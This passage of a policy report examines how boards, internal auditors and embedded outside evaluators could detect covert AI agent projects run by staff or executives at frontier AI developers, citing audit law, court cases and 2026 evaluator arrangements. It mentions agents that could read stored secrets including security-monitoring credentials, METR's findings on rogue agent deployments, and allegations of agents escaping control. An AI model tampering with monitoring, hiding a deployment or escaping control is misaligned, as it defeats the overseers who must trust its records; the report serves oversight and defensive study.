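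A developer can make its logs harder to tamper with by copying them, as soon as its systems write them, to storage that executives cannot edit. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the previous one, so that a later change or deletion reveals a mismatch. This would have been useful against the Volkswagen employees who destroyed files once an investigation was coming. It doesn't help with entries that were false from the start, and executives could still run an agent on machines whose logs aren't copied.

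But they would need help to do that, and their instructions would create new evidence. A developer could allow confidential projects to use code names in the register but forbid anyone to leave a project out. An engineer ordered to omit one would then know that the order broke a written rule.

Agents can also threaten the records without being told to. Axios reported that during the July incident, OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in the company's own security monitoring tool. Nothing in that account suggests that the agents used any of them to falsify the monitoring. But logs are less reliable evidence about an agent that has access to them, so the stored copy should be out of the agent's reach too.

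### Costs to research and to staff privacy

If a reviewer needs half an hour for each of the 15 unexplained jobs, the nightly check takes only seven and a half hours, or about one person's working day. Making the records good enough to compare takes more work, because researchers would have to label jobs accurately and stop sharing logins. They also start many experiments that they abandon the same afternoon. Most of those would need no register entry under the exemption suggested for quarterly reports, which lasts until a system gets a login, code permissions or a budget.

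Stricter controls would be much more burdensome. Anthropic's earlier plans included a possible project to test a system in which staff would use models only through a controlled interface, without handling the weights directly, even for research and training. That could produce a nearly complete log, but it could also slow researchers who study a model by changing its internal workings. Anthropic chose to start with two other security projects, one of which examined how much productivity the company would lose by running its work on isolated networks. In May 2026 the company doubted that such networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

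Staff would also lose some privacy. A log of everything employees ask an internal model may include questions about an illness, a complaint about a manager or the draft of a letter to a regulator. Anthropic's list of candidate projects also included software that flags unusual activity by users, and continuous vetting of people in high-risk jobs. Both could help catch a thief, but an executive with a hidden agent could use the software to find out which employee had been investigating the agent.

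To match the records, a reviewer needs to know only who started a job, which model it used, what credentials it held and what it cost. The reviewer could begin with those facts and read the content only if a difference remained unexplained and a second person outside the project's management agreed. Employees should also be able to contact the board's safety committee without leaving an entry in logs their executives can read.

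## Who checks the records: internal audit, the board and outside evaluators

Someone has to compare a developer's records and ask about the differences. Internal auditors, directors or outside evaluators could do this, but the people they question may control their jobs. Their findings would depend mainly on which records they can see and who can dismiss them.

### Internal audit

Internal audit is a team of employees who check whether a company's controls work. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee, rather than to the executives whose work they check. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposed such a team for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, none of which seemed to have one. He notes that directors mostly work part-time and learn about risks from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. The head of internal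 audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are.

At OpenAI in 2022, an internal auditor could have sent the directors the Deployment Safety Board's decisions without waiting for Toner to ask. Schuett thinks it is difficult to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed in the case of Altman's dismissal the following year. He also suggests that staff could take concerns to internal audit, which is independent of their managers, without confidential information leaving the company.

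*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes model, system and governance audits. A model audit tests what a model can do, a system audit checks the access controls, logs and monitoring around it, and a governance audit checks who can approve a project or override a refusal. Testing the model would reveal nothing about the six engineers' agent in the opening example, because the company already knows about that model. A system audit would be far more likely to find the agent because it covers the access records. Gomez and colleagues also rate system audits as cheaper and less disruptive than model audits, with results that go out of date more slowly. Yet most outside checks that developers commission are tests of models.

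An auditor who checks only what is running on one day each year has a one-in-four chance of catching a three-month project. Reading a year of stored logs would cover the whole period, provided nobody has deleted them.

Internal auditors should catch many unsanctioned teams (Case A), because no executive has a reason to obstruct the audit. A project with a false description (Case C) takes more work to catch, because the auditors would have to compare the description with the agent's credentials and approval log, or watch the agent run.

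### When executives override the controls

An executive project (Case B) is the hardest case for auditors, because executives run many of the controls being tested. Financial auditors assume that managers at any company could override its controls, so they examine unusual accounting entries even when they suspect nobody. Auditors at an AI developer could similarly examine exceptions, such as logins granted outside the normal procedure, logs that were switched off, or temporary approvals that never expired. Honest companies have these exceptions too, but someone can normally explain who asked for each one and why.

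Internal audit has caught senior executives. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit at the American telecoms company WorldCom, was looking into ordinary costs that the company had recorded as investments. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chairman of the audit committee instead, and WorldCom soon admitted that it had misrecorded $3.8 billion. Cooper succeeded because she could reach a director without Sullivan's permission and her team had got into the accounting system, where it could read the entries directly.

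Many internal auditors are in a weaker position. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, regardless of the formal reporting lines. An executive who sets the auditors' budget or decides their promotions can influence them without giving orders. The audit committee should therefore make those decisions itself, and only the committee should be able to dismiss the head of internal audit. Schuett also points out that few people know both AI and auditing. A developer might therefore hire auditors from its own research teams, who would then be checking their friends' work.

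### What happened when the law required companies to report weak controls

The United States has required something similar for company accounts since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Managers of listed companies must assess their controls over financial reporting every year and disclose any "material weakness", a flaw that could let a significant error into the accounts. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls.

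*How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) examines companies that later had to correct their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had disclosed those weaknesses while the accounts were wrong, and the proportion that did so fell over time. Companies that needed outside funding were less likely to disclose them.

Some of these companies may not have known about the weaknesses. The study also selected companies whose controls had failed, so it can't show how many errors the law prevented. But the managers had a legal duty to look for weaknesses, and many had outside auditors checking their work. An AI developer's voluntary statement that its controls are sound deserves less trust than theirs, particularly if the developer is trying to raise money.

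One developer, Anthropic, now has to comply with the law. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The dates below follow the long-standing rules for newly listed companies and assume that Anthropic's financial year ends in December.

| Duty | When it applies to Anthropic |
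|---|---|
| Protection for employees who report fraud against investors | From the listing |
| Chief executive and finance chief personally certify company reports | From the first annual report, in early 2027 |
| Audit committee made up entirely of independent directors | Within a year of the listing |
| Management's assessment of financial controls | From the second annual report, in early 2028 |
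| Outside auditor's opinion on those controls | Also early 2028 |

These duties would do little to expose a hidden agent directly, because they concern the accounts. The engineers' $50,000 a month comes to $150,000 a quarter, less than a thousandth of 1% of the $16.96 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for its third quarter. Even the 2.88 million accelerator-hours in the earlier example of a hidden training run would cost only $5.8 million at $2 each, or about 0.03% of that revenue. An auditor looking for errors that matter to investors would have no reason to examine either. Nasdaq, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, does not require its listed companies to have internal audit.

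Listing on a stock exchange may also help, because a company that lies to investors about what its agents do could be committing securities fraud if the lie matters to the share price. Federal investigators could then demand its records, which they could not do over a broken promise to the board.

### The directors' duty to find out

OpenAI and Anthropic were both incorporated in Delaware. Under *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the state's Court of Chancery, directors of Delaware companies must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings them important information. They can be personally liable if they make no such effort, or if they have a system and consciously ignore it.

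Shareholders seldom won these cases, but the courts have since let several proceed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and did not require managers to report on food safety. The 2021 Boeing ruling applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also have a duty of oversight, usually limited to their own part of the business, and must report serious warning signs upwards.

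Directors of an AI developer would take a legal risk if they received no regular reports on autonomous agents, because they would find it hard to argue that agents were a side issue. A head of research who knew about the engineers' loop and deliberately kept quiet might also be in breach of duty. Courts ask whether directors acted in good faith, so a board that demanded quarterly reports on agents and received false ones would probably be protected from liability, even though it would know no more about the hidden work than a board that never asked for reports.

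Shareholders also tend to bring these claims after a disaster, and a covert agent that merely made training cheaper would give them nothing to complain about.

Directors can best check a project run by executives if the executives can't replace them. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). But the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, so most of the board doesn't owe its seats to the founders. Those directors still need a source of information independent of the founders.

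### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has unusually strong protection. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the company restructure on terms that kept the committee within the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors. Under those terms the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit. The committee's chair was to be a member of the foundation's board but only an observer on the company's. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider the mission, not shareholders' interests.

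An executive running a hidden agent would find it hard to get rid of such a committee, but he might not need to, because its clearest power is over releases and the agent is never released. The terms also cover how OpenAI develops models, so the committee could probably demand restrictions on an internal agent if it knew about it. It would need its own auditors to find a hidden one.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This allegation concerns agents escaping control rather than people hiding them. If the case goes ahead, it could still reveal how many of the incidents reached the committee and how quickly. Outsiders currently have no better way to judge how much the committee sees.

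### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models and controls what they can do. An internal team checks that the monitoring and controls work, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board hears from both and makes sure that problems get fixed.

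This comes close to what Schuett wanted, because the directors would no longer hear only from the chief executive. But the Accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method, and the companies are to develop the standards themselves at regular meetings. A committee could also do everything described here just by reading the reports it receives, without asking whether they omit any projects.

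The government has since set up a Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force will report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027. OpenAI says the agreements it signed with outside assessors in November support its commitments under the Accord.

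### METR's pilot at four developers

The most extensive outside assessment took place before the Accord. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, found that the small rogue deployments agents could plausibly start would not be highly robust. In particular, METR thought agents could not hide a deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company.

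People could hide a covert project more easily because they can explain away the evidence and, if executives run the project, may be able to call off the investigation.

METR listed several weaknesses in the exercise. A company could withdraw without explanation at any point before it approved its own non-public information for the report, so readers cannot tell whether more than four companies originally took part. The companies could also remove non-public details about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only when it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It said that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected how it designed the process and some of its decisions.

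The conclusion may still be right. METR did not need the companies' approval for the published report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, and it tested the models itself. But it relied heavily on the companies for facts about internal use. If the employees who answered METR's questions did not know about a covert agent, METR would probably not have learned of it either.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

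An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the developer with continuing access to its models and staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by October, six METR employees at Anthropic had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can require METR to redact information in narrow, predefined categories, but it cannot veto publication. METR may say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

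Anthropic's staff may, with some exceptions, share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This may be the most valuable of the terms for exposing a hidden project, because an engineer who thinks nothing is wrong could mention the agent in casual conversation to someone who knows what Anthropic has said in public.

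OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but thezvi, who welcomed the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November, thinks they do not provide it. The table describes both companies' agreements with evaluators as of the end of November.

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture |
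| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; OpenAI can withhold some information |
| METR, at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a separate test of monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's tests of how its models behave | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
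| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Study models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. Transluce will stay for six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

None of the tasks at OpenAI is to look for undisclosed agents. The six engineers' agent does what the engineers tell it, so a test for models that work against their developer might find nothing wrong. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, but the engineers did not train anything.

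The rules about talking to staff are a bigger obstacle. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who is not on the list and wants to report an executive project would therefore have to let the company know first. The same report quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

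Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is sensible because employees can be wrong about projects they only partly understand. Apollo still has some leverage, because it can tell readers when OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Both companies chose their own evaluators. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI also set different terms for each evaluator, with very different amounts of time and access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, which should help, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to soften its criticism. Goodfire's position is particularly awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered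 buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned the idea down.

METR's team at Anthropic therefore has the best chance of finding an unsanctioned team or a misreported purpose. It could also find a project run by executives, if they failed to keep METR's team away from the people and records that would reveal it. The assessors at OpenAI would probably need luck to find any of the three.

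### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which rate audits by how much confidence they justify. They range from a time-limited assessment of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. A six-week pilot in which the developer chose the people and documents would rank low on this scale. Auditing a covert project run by executives calls for a level near the top, because the people providing the evidence have something to hide.

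Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028, so outside checks there will no longer be entirely voluntary. How well these audits can expose a hidden project will depend on whether the auditors can choose which records to read.

### Finding what nobody shows the auditor

Auditors distinguish between checking that a record is true and checking that the records are complete. To check that recorded stock exists, an auditor picks an entry in the company's books and looks for the goods in the warehouse. To find out whether any stock is missing from the books, she has to start with goods in the warehouse and look for their entries.

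In the earlier example of a nightly check, the register listed 75 agents, and 90 jobs had credentials that could change code or spend money. Suppose an auditor picks 30 agents from the register at random and examines each one thoroughly. If one registered agent has a false description, she has a 40% chance of picking it. If the engineers never registered their agent, she has no chance of finding it, even if she examines all 75. If she picked 30 of the 90 jobs instead, she would have a 33% chance of picking the engineers' agent, and she could raise that to 100% by checking them all.

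Gomez and colleagues include a step in which internal auditors construct an "audit universe", a list of everything they might audit. If project leaders write that list, even a careful audit will miss whatever they left out. Auditors should draw it up from credentials, computing bills and network records taken directly from the systems that produce them.

An embedded evaluator with an employee's access might be able to do the same. METR could ask Anthropic for a list of the credentials that can change code and who owns each one. That would not require customer data or details of the model's architecture. Excluding legally privileged material is more of a problem, because a company can send sensitive discussions through its lawyers. It would help if METR reported how much material Anthropic withholds as privileged.

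### Planting a test project

A board could also test how well its checks work by secretly authorising two or three engineers to run a harmless, unregistered agent with a small budget on copies of the company's real systems. The directors would then see who noticed, how long it took and whether the warning reached them. A second test could use a registered agent with a misleading description.

Schuett suggests that internal audit could commission outsiders to attack the company's security and report the weaknesses, though he doesn't suggest planting a covert project to test reviewers. OpenAI has worked with METR on a stress test of its monitoring and plans another assessment. These exercises resemble a planted-project test, but neither would measure whether reviewers notice a project that their colleagues are hiding.

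A few tests with planted agents would not prove much. Checks that find only half of all hidden agents would still find three out of three 12.5% of the time. Finding ten out of ten would be much stronger evidence, because the same checks would do so only about 0.1% of the time. Even one missed agent would be useful, because the board could trace which record should have revealed it and who was supposed to read that record.

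An executive caught with a real hidden agent could claim it was a test, so the directors should write down the details of each planted project beforehand and leave them with outside lawyers. They should also tell staff that tests take place, though not when, because safety reviewers who feel tricked may stop trusting the board. The method works least well for projects run by an executive. The board could ask an executive to take part and order the engineers to keep quiet, but the engineers' careers would not really be at risk, and fear for their careers may be what keeps a real project secret.

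### Leaks, cost and false confidence

Developers worry that people who check their work will leak trade secrets. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The concern is genuine, because the details needed to judge a model's risks can also be the ones a competitor most wants. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, making them work in secure rooms or limiting how long they can see a file. But looking for a hidden agent requires far less sensitive material than testing a model does, such as the names of credential owners and the size of a computing bill, which would be of little use to a competitor.

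The cost of internal audit should not be a serious obstacle for the largest companies. Fifty auditors at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, about 0.04% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The time of researchers and executives is harder to spare. Schuett expects some of them to find internal audit annoying and bureaucratic, and thinks it could delay a release by weeks or months if it found a serious flaw. He answers that rushing is expensive too, citing the $100 billion that Google's parent company lost in market value after the chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Checks for hidden agents should delay releases less, because they don't have to take place just before one.

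A more serious objection is that outside review could create false confidence. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic used banks as a comparison, but Krell points out that banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of examined practice.

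The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports him. According to Mother Jones, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Their findings still gave OpenAI reason to be uncomfortable, so a small team can be useful. But they knew which incident they were investigating, whereas a team looking for a hidden project would not know where to begin.

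A clean audit report is reassuring only if audits of that kind usually find hidden projects, just as public silence about such projects is reassuring only if they usually come to light. A thorough audit and a superficial one could both find nothing, so a director cannot tell which one she has received unless somebody has tested the audit.
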